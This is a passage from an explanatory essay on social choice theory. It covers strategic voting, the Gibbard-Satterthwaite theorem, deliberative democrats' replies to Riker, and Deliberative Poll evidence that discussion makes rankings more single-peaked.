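If everyone votes sincerely, B wins by a point. The three already give A as many points as they can, but they can take points from B by ranking it last, and A then wins. If the other two expect this, they can rank C first, and C wins even though all five voters prefer B to C.

In that case the three would have done better with sincere ballots, which would have elected A. Their best ballot depends on what the other two do, so they have to guess. If each bloc votes together and uses only the ballots in the table, one bloc would always have done better with its other ballot.

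### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. Gibbard proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) that every significant voting system that leaves nothing to chance is open to strategic voting. Satterthwaite reached the same result independently and connected it to Arrow's theorem in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions* (1974).

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers voting rules that pick exactly one winner from three or more alternatives, whatever rankings the voters submit. If every alternative wins under at least one combination of rankings, and no voter can ever get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking, then the rule must be a dictatorship, in which the same person's first choice always wins.

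The theorem is about a single voter acting alone. In the example, if only one of the three voters moved B to last place, B would fall to 6 points and tie with A. She could elect A by herself if the rule broke ties alphabetically.

Gibbard's proof covers ballots of any kind, not just rankings. Grading the alternatives avoids Arrow's theorem but not Gibbard's, because voters can exaggerate their grades.

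### The link to independence

List names vulnerability to strategic voting as one drawback of violating Arrow's independence condition. The first two rows of the table show why. Every voter keeps A and B in the same order, yet A moves from behind B to ahead of it in the result, which independence forbids. The three strategic voters had already ranked A above B and couldn't help A further by reordering those two, so they changed the result by misreporting where they ranked C.

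*Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny 2001) gives nearly identical proofs of the two theorems side by side. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite proof replaces independence with monotonicity, which requires a winning alternative to keep winning if ballots change without moving any other alternative above it.

Any rule that is immune to strategic voting must be monotonic, meaning that if A wins, A still wins after a voter changes her ballot without moving anything above A. Suppose such a change makes B win instead. If her old ballot ranked B above A, a voter who truly holds that ranking would gain by submitting the new ballot. If it ranked A above B, so does the new one, and a voter who truly holds the new ranking would gain by submitting the old ballot. Reny shows that, with three or more alternatives, a monotonic rule that always elects a unanimous first choice is a dictatorship.

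Satisfying independence is not enough to prevent strategic voting, however. Pairwise majority satisfies it, but needs a further rule to pick a winner when there is a cycle. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner and a voter prefers y to x. She already votes for y against x, so lying cannot help y in that contest. But she can vote for a third option, z, against x even though she prefers x to z, and hope to create a false cycle that the further rule settles in favor of y.

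### Rules that reward honesty

With two alternatives, majority rule gives nobody a reason to lie. With more than two, a rule can still give nobody a reason to lie if preferences are single-peaked. Suppose three voters want to raise school spending by 0, 3 and 6, and the town adopts the median request. The voter who wants 6 gains nothing by asking for 20, since the median stays at 3, and asking for less than 3 would move the result away from what she wants. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, point out that a group cannot simply require such preferences. Rejecting ballots that were not single-peaked would force some people to misreport.

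A group could also prevent strategic voting by drawing one ballot at random and adopting its first choice. Everyone would then vote sincerely, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn. In the five-person example, A would have a 60 percent chance of winning and B a 40 percent chance. Voters would also have no reason to misreport if the group picked two alternatives at random and held a majority vote between them. Gibbard proved in 1977 that every rule that uses chance and is immune to strategic voting is a lottery over simpler rules, in each of which at most one voter matters or at most two alternatives can win. Few electorates would accept such a rule for an important decision, so in practice voters will sometimes have a reason to misreport.

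### Whether anyone can know the true preferences

Riker also noted that observers see ballots, not preferences. "All we ever know are revealed tastes," he wrote, so nobody can be certain when voting is strategic. He concluded that because any ballot may be strategic, nobody can recover voters' true preferences or know whether an outcome matched them.

Even a preference that every ballot shares can misrepresent what voters think. In the election that C won, all five voters ranked C above B on their ballots, although all five prefer B to C.

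In *All Men Are Liars*, Mackie defends his objection that doubt about any one vote does not extend to all votes together. He argues that we know people sometimes misreport their preferences only because we have learned their real preferences on other occasions. Someone who had seen only one set of ballots, and nothing else of human life, would have no reason to suspect strategic voting. Mackie also notes that Riker's reasoning would make all communication meaningless, since any single statement may be a lie.

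Mackie thinks observers can infer people's preferences from a series of votes on similar issues, from what people say in public debate, and from general knowledge of other people. These judgments may be wrong, but in his view they are good enough for ordinary purposes. Riker made such judgments himself when he used a letter that Pliny the Younger wrote about 1,900 years ago to identify three factions in the Roman Senate and estimate their sizes. He concluded that strategic voting had helped produce the better outcome.

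Strategic voters also need this kind of knowledge. The three who wanted A had to know that B was the main threat. Dowding, who defends much of Riker's case, accepts Mackie's similar point that an agenda setter must have a good idea of what people prefer.

Mackie's argument refutes the claim that preferences are completely unknowable, but it does not show that a longer record of votes is always more informative. Someone who supports a small party but votes for a large one at every election leaves a consistent record, and ten more elections would not reveal which party they prefer. Conitzer and Walsh describe a worse case, in which most people like a candidate but vote for others because they expect her to do badly. She loses, and nobody learns how popular she was. In such cases, evidence of voters' preferences has to come from something other than ballots.

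### Open strategy and moderate outcomes

Sometimes strategic voters provide that evidence themselves. Mackie reports that during the disputes over the Powell amendment and the Wilmot Proviso, some participants openly told their audiences that they were voting strategically. A vote can therefore be strategic without deceiving anyone, which weakens the link between strategy and hidden preferences. It also complicates deliberative democrats' hope that honest discussion will lead to sincere voting. Such announcements are more useful for understanding legislators, who explain their votes in public, than citizens, who vote in secret. An announcement may also be strategic, for instance if a politician wants to excuse an unpopular vote.

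Mackie also calls strategic voting "a boon, not a bane" because it can keep outcomes near the center of opinion. In the three-voter town from the chaos theorems, voter A could have stopped the path to (9,7) by voting against the move from (3,-1) to (-2,2), even though he slightly preferred (-2,2).

This is a good reply to the fear that majority voting can lead to any outcome, but it does not hold for every voting rule. In the Borda example, strategic voting by both sides elected an alternative that everyone thought worse than B. A moderate outcome also does not make the ballots easier to interpret. An observer who assumed that A voted sincerely would wrongly conclude that he preferred (3,-1) to (-2,2). Mackie therefore answers Riker's worry about bad outcomes better than his worry about what anyone can learn from the votes.

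### How often voters desert their favorites

The theorem doesn't establish how often people vote strategically. To do so, they need to know how others will vote, and under some rules they also need to do difficult calculations. Under plurality, the calculation is easy because voters only have to drop a candidate who cannot win and support whichever of the leading two they prefer. Under the Borda count, a voter who knows the other ballots can put the candidate she wants to elect in first place, then fill each lower place with any candidate who would not overtake that candidate from there. John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that instant runoff is harder to manipulate. No known method quickly finds a successful false ballot in every case as the number of candidates grows. This is little protection in a small contest, because four candidates can be ranked in only 24 ways and a computer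 can try them all.

Dowding guesses that at most 5 to 10 percent of voters vote tactically in the ordinary sense. Anyone measuring tactical voting has to separate voters who think strategically from those who abandon their favorite, because a voter who would abandon a hopeless candidate has no need to if her favorite is one of the two leaders.

The economists Kei Kawai and Yasutora Watanabe made this distinction in *Inferring Strategic Voting* (2013), using results from a Japanese general election. Their statistical model relied on differences between similar municipalities in different electoral districts. If everyone voted sincerely, these places should vote similarly, but strategic voters should also respond to which candidates have a chance of winning in their own district. Kawai and Watanabe estimated that 63 to 85 percent of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4 to 4.2 percent of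 these strategic voters voted for someone other than their favorite. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about voters and come from one country, so they do not give a general rate.

An election result can still be informative when a large number of people vote strategically. Suppose 4 percent of all voters in a plurality election desert their favorites. If they had all voted sincerely, the gap between the top two candidates could have changed by at most 8 percentage points, so a candidate who won by 10 points would still have won. But if the same 4 percent all deserted a small party that 8 percent of voters liked best, they would halve its recorded support. Ballots may then be good evidence of which leading candidate voters preferred but poor evidence of how much support the others had.

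### Measuring preferences outside the vote

Surveys can fill some of this gap. In an article on Bet On It, Caplan complains that Riker took almost no interest in research on public opinion. Researchers can use a survey to ask for a full ranking, whereas a plurality ballot records only one name. Respondents also have no strategic reason to misreport their preferences if their answers do not affect who wins. Researchers can then compare the answers with the votes and estimate what sincere ballots would have produced.

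Respondents may still lie for other reasons. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misreporting one's views under social pressure, which can make an unpopular policy look popular. A list experiment reduces this pressure. Each person in one randomly chosen group reports only how many of several harmless statements they agree with, while another group does the same with a sensitive statement added to the list. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has had to admit it. The method estimates agreement across the group but doesn't provide each person's ranking.

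Respondents again have a motive to answer strategically if they know that a survey will decide something. If a city promised to adopt whatever policy its residents rated highest, it would be holding a vote, and residents could exaggerate their ratings. Surveys are therefore most useful for checking a vote when they have no direct effect on the decision. For many past elections, including that of 1860, no such survey exists, and Riker's doubt about the voters' true rankings is much harder to dismiss there.

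Where good surveys exist, Riker's general claim can be checked election by election. If a reliable survey had found the true rankings of the five voters, an observer would know that C's victory misrepresented them, because all five preferred B to C. But the observer still could not say that the group wanted B, because the Borda count elects B from those sincere rankings while pairwise majority elects A.

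## The deliberative democrats' reply

An observer who knew everyone's true rankings would still need a rule for combining them. Deliberative democrats answer Riker at an earlier stage, by asking how people came to hold their rankings and whether free discussion would have changed them before anyone voted.

### Habermas on reasons and legitimacy

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas supplied much of the theory behind this answer. His *Theory of Communicative Action* came out in German in 1981 and in English in 1984 and 1987, so Americans were reading Riker's attack on voting at about the same time as Habermas's case for discussion. Mackie thinks this coincidence influenced deliberative theory. If democracy was good but voting was bad, something else had to make democracy good, and theorists who chose discussion tended to treat voting as an afterthought.

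Habermas distinguished two ways of getting others to cooperate. In strategic action, a person influences others for his own ends, for example with threats, rewards or deception. In communicative action, people try to reach an understanding, so each makes claims that the others may challenge and must be ready to defend them with reasons. A member of Congress who offers her vote on crop prices in return for a harbor is acting strategically. If she argues instead that the harbor would prevent shipwrecks, her colleagues can ask whether that is true, whether the government ought to pay for it, and whether she believes it herself.

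In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas applied this idea to law. His discourse principle holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. A law's legitimacy then depends on the reasons for it, not just on how many people wanted it beforehand.

Riker took people's rankings as fixed inputs to a vote, whereas Habermas treated the ranking a person brings to a discussion as a provisional opinion. In the schools example, the third bloc would rather have no program than one that excludes church schools. Its members would have to explain this to the second bloc, which wants aid for public schools above all, and either side might change its mind.

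The discourse principle is better at ruling laws out than at choosing one. A law that only enriched its sponsor's relatives would fail the test, but all three school bills might pass it, since a reasonable person could defend each. Habermas accepted that discussions have to stop and that a majority may then decide. He saw the vote as a break in a discussion that continues afterwards, so the losers need not admit they were wrong and can keep trying to persuade people. This gives a minority a reason to accept defeat, but it does not help when majorities cycle, because whichever bill passes, a majority would prefer to replace it with another.

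### The hope of unanimity

Joshua Cohen answered Riker in 1986 by treating votes as evidence of the common good. In 1989 he described an ideal deliberative procedure for real institutions to imitate. Its participants are free, in that only the results and preconditions of their discussion bind them. They decide on proposals by the reasons for and against them. They have equal rights in the discussion, and wealth and power do not affect anyone's chance to contribute. They aim at a consensus that each can accept for good reasons, but they may not reach one, in which case they vote under some form of majority rule. Cohen expected people who had looked for reasons acceptable to everyone to vote differently from people who had not.

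In 1986 the political theorist Jon Elster described a more ambitious hope, that no aggregation would be necessary "since a rational discussion would tend to produce unanimous preferences" (quoted in List). Elster himself had doubts, objecting that time is always limited, often most severely when the question is important, and that a group that falls short of unanimity still has preferences to aggregate.

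Few theorists now rely on unanimity. In deliberative polls, where randomly chosen citizens discuss a policy for a weekend, opinions tend to change but do not usually become unanimous. List points out that if deliberation were defined as discussion that ends in consensus, real examples would be rare.

A group that waits for consensus is also using an aggregation rule, since nothing passes until everybody agrees. If Congress had decided on school aid this way, the first bloc could have kept its favorite outcome, no aid, by refusing to be persuaded, even though two thirds of the members would have preferred aid for both kinds of school.

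A consensus is also not always good evidence that the group is right. List describes a tradeoff on questions with a correct answer, where discussion makes each person more reliable but their opinions less independent. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If discussion raises each person's reliability to 70 percent but leads them all to follow the same speaker, their unanimous verdict is right only 70 percent of the time.

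### David Miller's argument

Deliberative democrats do not need unanimity to answer Riker. List observed in 2002 that unanimity is sufficient but not necessary to make the aggregation problem disappear. The British political theorist David Miller (not the Nicholas Miller who proposed the uncovered set) had already argued in 1992 that discussion followed by a vote is less vulnerable to arbitrary rules and strategic voting than a vote alone.

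He argues in part that discussion removes some preferences. People may give up a preference that depends on a factual mistake, and they find it hard to defend one that is openly bigoted or narrowly selfish. Removing a few rankings can end a cycle. Suppose each bloc in the schools example has 33 members, and 17 members of the third bloc learn something that changes their ranking from z-x-y to z-y-x. Nobody's first choice has changed, but the cycle is gone, because aid for public schools only (y) now beats no aid (x) by 50 votes to 49 and aid for both (z) by 66 to 33.

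Some people may stop voicing a preference but still vote for it in secret. The argument works better when discussion changes what people believe than when it only changes what they are willing to say.

Miller also argued that when people disagree about several issues at once, discussion may reveal what those issues are, and the group can then vote on each separately.

Finally, he suggested that a deliberating group can choose a decision rule to suit the question. A committee choosing the safest bridge design might want the rule most likely to produce the correct answer, whereas friends planning a holiday might want one that produces a compromise nobody hates. *Beating the system* (2003), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, reports a similar argument that reasoned debate may be too slow and messy for everyday decisions, but people could use it to choose how to make those decisions,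 for example by a particular voting system or by a market.

This would answer Riker's objection that no rule is clearly the fairest, because the group would have its own reason for using one. But in the example with 55 voters, five rules elect five different candidates, so if discussion has already revealed everyone's ranking, each candidate's supporters know which rule to recommend, and the dispute about candidates becomes a dispute about rules. Riker had warned that institutions in general would become disputed in this way. A group can avoid the problem by choosing its rule before its members know how they will divide.

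### Whether free discussion would bring stability

Jack Knight and James Johnson took a more cautious view in a 1994 article on aggregation and deliberation. List credits them, along with Coleman and Ferejohn, with distinguishing two charges that Riker had treated as one. Collective choices are unstable if majority preferences cycle, and ambiguous if the outcome depends on the procedure. Discussion could solve one problem without solving the other. The 55 voters, for example, have no cycle, but their choice is as ambiguous as it could be.

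Knight and Johnson allowed that discussion might reduce instability by leading people to agree about what divides them. But free discussion can also raise new considerations, each of which may add a dimension to the dispute. In the schools example, suppose the third bloc at first ranked the bills z-y-x, so that y was the Condorcet winner. Somebody then argues that a program for public schools only would discriminate against religious families, and the whole bloc moves to z-x-y. The argument is sincere and appeals to fairness, but it creates a majority cycle.

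Discussion can make agreement harder in other ways. Mackie imagines people who all want to end a failed war. As they talk, they discover that one is a pacifist, another a nationalist who wants to fight somewhere else, and another a traitor who favors the enemy. They may find one another's reasons so repellent that they cooperate less than before. Mackie complains that some theorists exclude such cases by definition, counting only discussion with desirable features as deliberation. A legislature can easily schedule more discussion, but nobody knows how to guarantee that it will have those features.

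David van Mill argued in 1996 that the paradoxes of social choice also apply to the outcomes deliberative democrats want. If anybody may speak and propose anything, people's rankings after the discussion can still form a cycle. Rules could prevent this by restricting who takes part or what they may propose, but they would limit the freedom and equality that were supposed to make the outcome legitimate. "Too much participation and we do not get stability," he wrote in a passage that List quotes, while too little leaves the system overly constrained. His later book, *Deliberation, social choice and absolutist democracy*, considers limits on participation as one way around Arrow's theorem.

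Structure-induced equilibrium raised the same difficulty, since it lasts only while the rules forbid the proposals that would defeat it. Deliberative democrats who want stability without such a ban have to show that discussion would change what people want.

### The reconciliation of Dryzek and List

In *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003), the political theorist John Dryzek and Christian List argued that the impossibility theorems identify conditions under which voting can give meaningful results, and that deliberation can promote those conditions. They did not claim that deliberation refutes the theorems, which are mathematical results. They concluded that social choice theory shows why democracy needs deliberation, not that democracy is impossible.

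List's *Democracy, deliberation, and voting* presents the underlying choice as a trilemma. For all but the simplest decisions, a procedure can meet at most two of three requirements: handling every pattern of disagreement, respecting majorities, and producing consistent results. A group loses little by using a procedure that can't handle some patterns of disagreement if discussion keeps those patterns from arising.

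Dryzek and List attributed four aspects to deliberation, which Mackie summarizes:

- The informational aspect is that people learn new facts and meet other points of view.
- The argumentative aspect is that they hear new arguments, notice hidden assumptions and inconsistencies, and separate questions of fact from questions of value.
- The reflective aspect is that they reconsider their preferences because they know they will have to justify them.
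- The social aspect is that talking and listening make them aware of their ties to the rest of the group.

Evidence could disprove any of these claims about what happens when people talk. Dryzek and List used them to support a series of conditional claims of the form "if discussion has a certain effect, then a condition of one of the theorems matters less and a meaningful result becomes more likely." The table lists the three conditional claims that Mackie discusses.

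| Effect of discussion | Condition it affects | How discussion might produce it | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| People report their rankings sincerely | The Gibbard-Satterthwaite requirement that nobody can gain by misreporting | People have to justify their preferences openly and may lose others' trust if they misrepresent them | Honesty or the fear of losing trust outweighs the gain from a false ballot |
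| People's rankings become less varied | Universal domain | People come to agree on what the disagreement is about | Enough of them adopt rankings that fit the shared understanding |
| The group decides issue by issue | The assumption, in both theorems, of a single choice among three or more alternatives | People uncover dimensions of the dispute that nobody had stated | Opinions on one issue do not depend on the outcome of another |

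If deliberation led people to report their preferences sincerely, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem would still be true but less important, because people would not take the opportunities they had to gain by misreporting. This effect is most plausible in a small group whose members vote openly and will meet again. A secret ballot weakens it, because nobody can compare a voter's ballot with what she said.

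Discussion also gives strategic voters the information they need. In the Borda example with five voters, the three who wanted A would have learned from an honest discussion that B was the main threat. Discussion therefore reduces strategic voting only if it discourages dishonesty more than it makes dishonesty easier.

List quotes Riker as accepting that a consistent result is guaranteed if discussion and education give voters "a common view of the political dimension". But Riker expected this only on "issues of minor importance". He therefore disagreed with the deliberative democrats about what discussion achieves, not about the mathematics. Mackie, who is skeptical of much of the deliberative reply, thinks discussion would almost certainly tend to narrow the range of voters' rankings.

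List reports a common objection, made by the economist Jonathan Aldred among others, that many questions do not fit on a single dimension. But weaker patterns of agreement also prevent cycles, so the mechanism need not work perfectly.

Even if it did work perfectly, voting rules could still disagree. Mackie gives a profile of 100 voters, in another context, that happens to show this:

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
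|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 14 | C | B | A |

These rankings are single-peaked, with the alternatives in the order A, B, C. There is no cycle, and A beats each of the others by 51 votes to 49. But B wins the Borda count by 135 points to A's 102, and every voter ranks B first or second. Discussion that produced these rankings would have removed the instability but not the ambiguity, so the voters would still need a reason to choose between pairwise majority rule and the Borda count.

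**Deciding issue by issue.** If a dispute combines several yes-or-no questions, the group can vote on each separately, and neither theorem applies to majority rule over two alternatives. Mackie replies that this does not always require deliberation, because under some conditions a parliamentary rule that lets any member demand a separate vote on each part of a proposal would have the same result. Discussion can still help the group identify the parts when nobody has noticed them yet.

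The larger difficulty is that majority votes on separate proposals can produce a package that a majority dislikes. Suppose five people vote on three proposals. Two of them favor all three, and each of the others favors a different one and opposes the other two. Every proposal passes by three votes to two. Yet if those three people care equally about each proposal, they would all rather reject the whole package than adopt it. Single-peaked preferences on each proposal don't prevent this, because preferences over two alternatives are always single-peaked. The participants would have to discuss the package as well as its parts, which brings back the choice among many alternatives that they were trying to avoid.

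Discussion might also help people use more information than rankings contain. Grading options instead of ranking them escapes Arrow's theorem only if people use the grades in the same way, and they are more likely to do so once they have explained to one another what they mean by "good" and "acceptable".

### The exchange with Aldred

In a comment on the paper, *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2004), Aldred called the attempt at reconciliation long overdue and agreed that much of the supposed conflict was an illusion. He thought the illusion came from mistaking many claims of rational choice theory for claims of social choice theory.

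He criticized, among other things, how Dryzek and List had used two of Arrow's conditions, universal domain and independence of irrelevant alternatives. In their reply, *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2004), they acknowledged that he had found some ambiguity in what they wrote about independence. They were less impressed by his account of the overall terms of their reconciliation.

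Discussion could help with one problem called independence but not with another. If the guests at the reception had agreed on which drinks to consider, the organizer could not have got beer by lengthening the list. But an agreed list would not have stopped the theologians from helping coffee by moving vodka above beer on their ballots. To justify using the Borda count anyway, the guests would have to trust one another's ballots, so this part of the reply depends on the claim about sincere reporting.

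### Mackie's objection

Mackie considers Dryzek and List's claims almost entirely true, but he does not think they defeat Riker. He argues that real political preferences do not produce cycles even when people have not deliberated, so there is little for deliberation to remedy. By offering discussion as a solution, deliberative democrats concede that voting has the problem Riker describes.

Deliberative democrats can answer that cycles may be rare because people discuss politics all the time, in newspapers, at work and at home. Mackie admits that this is possible but lists other explanations. People's beliefs are about the same world, their desires are similar because they are all human, and members of a community share a history. Loyalties that cut across social groups may also pull opinion toward the center. He asks whether a country in Iraq's situation would gain more from better deliberation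 or from stronger ties across its clans and main identity groups, and clearly favors the ties. He also argues that we should ask whether a problem exists before asking whether a remedy works, and he finds the evidence that cycles are hardly a problem stronger than the evidence that deliberation prevents them.

The deliberative reply also does not answer Riker's doubt about hidden preferences. A follower of Riker could say that even after a discussion, nobody knows whether people report their preferences sincerely, so nobody could tell whether the discussion had helped. Mackie rejects this doubt, but his reasons apply whether or not people have deliberated.

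Mackie's objection is strongest for large electorates choosing among a few candidates, where cycles are rare. Organized deliberation usually takes place in much smaller groups. In the internet polls that Andrew Myers analyzed, cycles were much more common when few people voted. Those polls were on nonpolitical questions, so the pattern may not carry over to a town council. Still, the pattern suggests that a council has more reason than a national electorate to want the effects that Dryzek and List describe.

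Mackie would keep deliberation even if it had none of those effects. He thinks its main value is that people give one another reasons, and that any narrowing of disagreement is a byproduct. People cannot learn from a vote why one alternative is better than another, and those who lose still have to obey the resulting law.

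## How discussion could prevent cycles, and the evidence that it does

Dryzek and List's claim that discussion can make rankings less varied relies on a pattern that the Scottish economist Duncan Black described in 1948. Rankings are single-peaked if the alternatives can be arranged along a line so that each person has a favorite and, on either side of it, likes alternatives less the farther away they are. People may have different favorites, but the same order has to fit them all. The line could run from cheapest to most expensive, for example, or from most urban to most rural.

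### The middle alternative and the median voter

Suppose a town is choosing between coal, gas and wind power, arranged in that order. Four of the six possible rankings fit the order: coal-gas-wind, gas-coal-wind, gas-wind-coal and wind-gas-coal. The other two, coal-wind-gas and wind-coal-gas, put gas last. So with three alternatives, rankings are single-peaked if there is one alternative that nobody ranks last. In the schools example, each bill comes last for a third of the members, so no order fits all their rankings.

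This is enough to rule out a cycle. Suppose nobody ranks gas last and a majority prefers coal to gas. Everyone in that majority must then rank coal first, gas second and wind last. The same majority therefore prefers coal to wind, so wind cannot beat coal to complete the cycle. The same reasoning, starting with a majority that prefers wind to gas, rules out a cycle in the other direction.

Black also showed which alternative wins, however many there are. If we line up an odd number of voters by their favorites, the median voter's favorite is the Condorcet winner, for the same reason that the median amount won when the town voted only on school spending. Black's argument depends only on the order of the alternatives, not the distances between them. Riker accepted the result but doubted that discussion would produce such rankings on major issues.

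The condition gets harder to meet as the number of alternatives grows. A given order fits 4 of the 6 possible rankings of three alternatives, 8 of the 24 rankings of four, and 16 of the 120 rankings of five. But the condition does not have to hold for everyone. *Two Concepts of Agreement* (List 2002) cites work by Richard Niemi and by Tullock and Campbell which found that majority preferences are likely to be consistent if 75 percent of people, or even fewer, fit the same order.

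### Agreeing on the question

List distinguishes two kinds of agreement. People agree substantively if they want the same thing. They have a meta-agreement if they see the choice in terms of the same dimension, whatever they want. He gives two reasons for deliberative democrats to aim at meta-agreement. First, unanimity is rare, and Cass Sunstein found that groups of like-minded people can move farther apart when each group talks among itself. Second, partial substantive agreement is only weakly connected with the absence of cycles, as William Gehrlein found when he measured how similar people's rankings were.

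List divides the route from discussion to single-peaked rankings into three steps, which List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, illustrate with energy:

1. People settle on a dimension. They notice that some energy sources are cheap but dirty and others clean but expensive, and come to see the choice as one between cost and the environment.
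2. They place the alternatives on it. They learn that coal is cheap and dirty, that gas is cleaner but costs more, and that wind is cleaner still and costs more again. (The example predates much of the fall in the price of wind power.)
3. Each person picks a favorite and ranks the rest by how far they lie from it. Someone who cares most about the environment ranks wind first, gas second and coal last.

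In List's admittedly simplified account, choosing the dimension is a question of values, placing the alternatives on it is often a question of fact, and ranking them by distance is a matter of rationality. He thinks agreement on the dimension is the hardest to reach. Two people who appeal to the public interest can disagree about whether it lies in economic growth or in protecting nature. List quotes the economist Dennis Mueller, who considered single-peaked preferences a mild assumption if an issue has a single dimension, but thought it implausible that an issue would have only one.

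Rankings can also become single-peaked without a meta-agreement. List and colleagues point out that people may copy the rankings of politicians they trust. If the politicians' rankings fit one order, so will their followers'. Rankings can also fit one order by coincidence. One person may be weighing cost against cleanliness and another may be weighing old technology against new, but both would put the alternatives in the order coal, gas, wind.

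Black's result holds in all these cases because it depends only on the rankings. A meta-agreement affects how people can accurately describe the winner. An official can call gas the town's compromise between cost and the environment if the whole town was weighing one against the other. If half the town was thinking about something else, gas still beats both rivals, but that description is wrong.

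### What the three steps demand

*On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (Ottonelli and Porello, 2012) discusses two examples from Aldred of how people can agree on a dimension without having single-peaked rankings. They might agree that hair color is what matters, but colors have no natural order. Hair length does have an order, but somebody may like very short and very long hair and dislike everything in between.

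Ottonelli and Porello answer that a person with these tastes is really judging by something other than length, such as how cool the hair looks. This answer saves the theory, but if every ranking that doesn't fit shows that the person never accepted the dimension, no ranking could count as evidence against the claim that agreement on a dimension leads to single-peaked rankings. Ottonelli and Porello make a similar point when they say that until people rank the alternatives, we know only that they are using the same words.

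Their main argument is that a meta-agreement requires much more than it seems to. If everyone in the town agreed that only cleanliness mattered, they would all give the same ranking, with wind first and coal last. To disagree along a line, people need two values, such as cheapness and cleanliness, and they have to see these as opposites, so that whatever is better by one is worse by the other.

They must then agree on the facts. The following three people all think the town is choosing between cost and the environment:

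| Person | What she wants | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cheapest power | Coal, gas, wind |
| 2 | A balance, though she would rather pay for wind than burn coal | Gas, wind, coal |
| 3 | The cleanest power, and she believes that leaks make gas dirtier than coal | Wind, coal, gas |

Coal beats gas, gas beats wind, and wind beats coal, each by two votes to one. The cycle exists only because the third person disagrees with the others about gas. If she came to believe that gas was cleaner than coal, she would rank wind first, gas second and coal third, and gas would beat both rivals. A discussion with good expert advice might well persuade her. But Ottonelli and Porello note that many political disputes are of this kind, between people who share a goal but disagree deeply about which policy would achieve it.

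People also have to mean the same thing by their words. Two kinds of feminist can both appeal to equality yet disagree about whether mandatory maternity leave is egalitarian. Ottonelli and Porello argue that respecting pluralism includes respecting such disagreements, and that a meta-agreement would have to eliminate them. It would also turn people who merely have different concerns into opponents at opposite ends of a line, and let others call anyone who doesn't fit the line irrational.

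They conclude that a meta-agreement may be harder to reach than a substantive one, because people can agree on a policy for different reasons. In many countries, for example, several kinds of feminists and liberals have supported gender quotas in the name of equality while disagreeing about what an equal society would look like.

This is a strong objection to the idea that a meta-agreement is an easy substitute for consensus, but it counts less against the hope that discussion prevents cycles. If people can reach the same ranking for different reasons, they can also reach single-peaked rankings for different reasons, as Ottonelli and Porello acknowledge. And not everyone needs a single-peaked ranking if 75 percent is usually enough to prevent cycles.

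Preferences also don't have to be single-peaked to prevent cycles. Amartya Sen proved in 1966 that a weaker condition, value restriction, is enough if the number of voters is odd and their rankings have no ties. It requires that every set of three alternatives include one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second or one that nobody ranks last. If everybody in the town disliked compromises and nobody ranked gas first, there would be no cycle. A taste for extremes, as in the hair example, therefore doesn't cause a cycle if everyone shares it. It can cause one when some people see an alternative as the natural compromise and others see it as the worst choice, as the second and third people in the table see gas.

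Value restriction is a partial answer to the complaint that real issues have several dimensions, because a group's preferences can satisfy it even if its members have no dimension in mind. But they are unlikely to satisfy it when policies can vary freely in two or more respects, as they do in the chaos theorems.

### Thirteen issues in nine Deliberative Polls

List and colleagues were the first to test empirically whether discussion brings rankings closer to a single order. They used nine Deliberative Polls, which are weekend discussions among randomly chosen citizens. James Fishkin, a co-author of the paper, developed the format. Before the weekend, the organizers interview the participants and send them balanced briefing materials. During the weekend, participants alternate between small-group discussions and sessions in which they question experts or policymakers. The small groups' moderators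 try not to steer participants toward any alternative or toward consensus. At the end, participants answer the original questions again.

These nine polls covered thirteen issues, and participants ranked three to five alternatives on each. Six Texas electric utilities asked how to meet future demand for power, and three of them also asked about broader goals such as low cost and environmental quality. A poll in New Haven, Connecticut, covered the future of the local airport and whether towns should share property-tax revenue. A national poll in Britain dealt with the monarchy, and one in Australia dealt with the head of state.

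The researchers used a number called S to measure how close the rankings were to being single-peaked. S is the largest share of participants whose rankings fit the same order. Suppose each bloc in the schools example has 33 members. Any order fits two of the three blocs, so S is 0.667, the lowest possible value for three alternatives without ties. If 17 members of the third bloc change from z-x-y to z-y-x, the order x, y, z fits 83 of the 99 members and S rises to 0.838. In a million randomly generated profiles with three alternatives, List and colleagues found that a Condorcet winner was more likely when S was higher.

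They expected discussion to have less effect on salient issues, those that had already received a lot of public attention, because people would have talked about them before.

| Salience | Issues | Average S before | Average S after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Six on energy policy in Texas, one on tax sharing in New Haven | 0.486 | 0.627 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | Three on energy goals in Texas | 0.308 | 0.424 | +0.116 |
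| High | British monarchy, Australian head of state, New Haven airport | 0.751 | 0.745 | -0.006 |
| All | Thirteen | 0.506 | 0.607 | +0.101 |

All three high-salience issues had only three alternatives, which makes a high S easier to reach and leaves less room for it to rise. The researchers therefore rescaled S so that 0 was the lowest possible value and 1 a perfect fit. The pattern remained, with average changes of 0.212 for low-salience issues, 0.149 for moderate and -0.014 for high.

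S rose most on tax sharing in New Haven, from 0.515 to 0.803. The alternatives had an obvious order: full local control, voluntary agreements between towns, state incentives to share, and a state requirement to share. Most of the Texas energy questions had no such order, yet S usually rose on them too. List and colleagues infer that discussion can help people construct a shared order as well as notice an existing one.

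### More disagreement, in better order

A group that comes to agree on its first choice will also tend to have a higher S, so the increase might only have reflected growing consensus. To check this, List and colleagues calculated an index of agreement, roughly the chance that two randomly chosen participants have the same first choice. The index rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell by 0.046 on average.

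In a poll for the Texas utility SWEPCO, 69 percent of participants with a single first choice chose new wind or solar facilities before the weekend. Afterwards, 51 percent chose conservation and 29 percent chose wind or solar. The index of agreement fell from 0.519 to 0.369, but S rose from 0.405 to 0.556. This supports List's view that people can come closer to a meta-agreement while their substantive disagreement grows.

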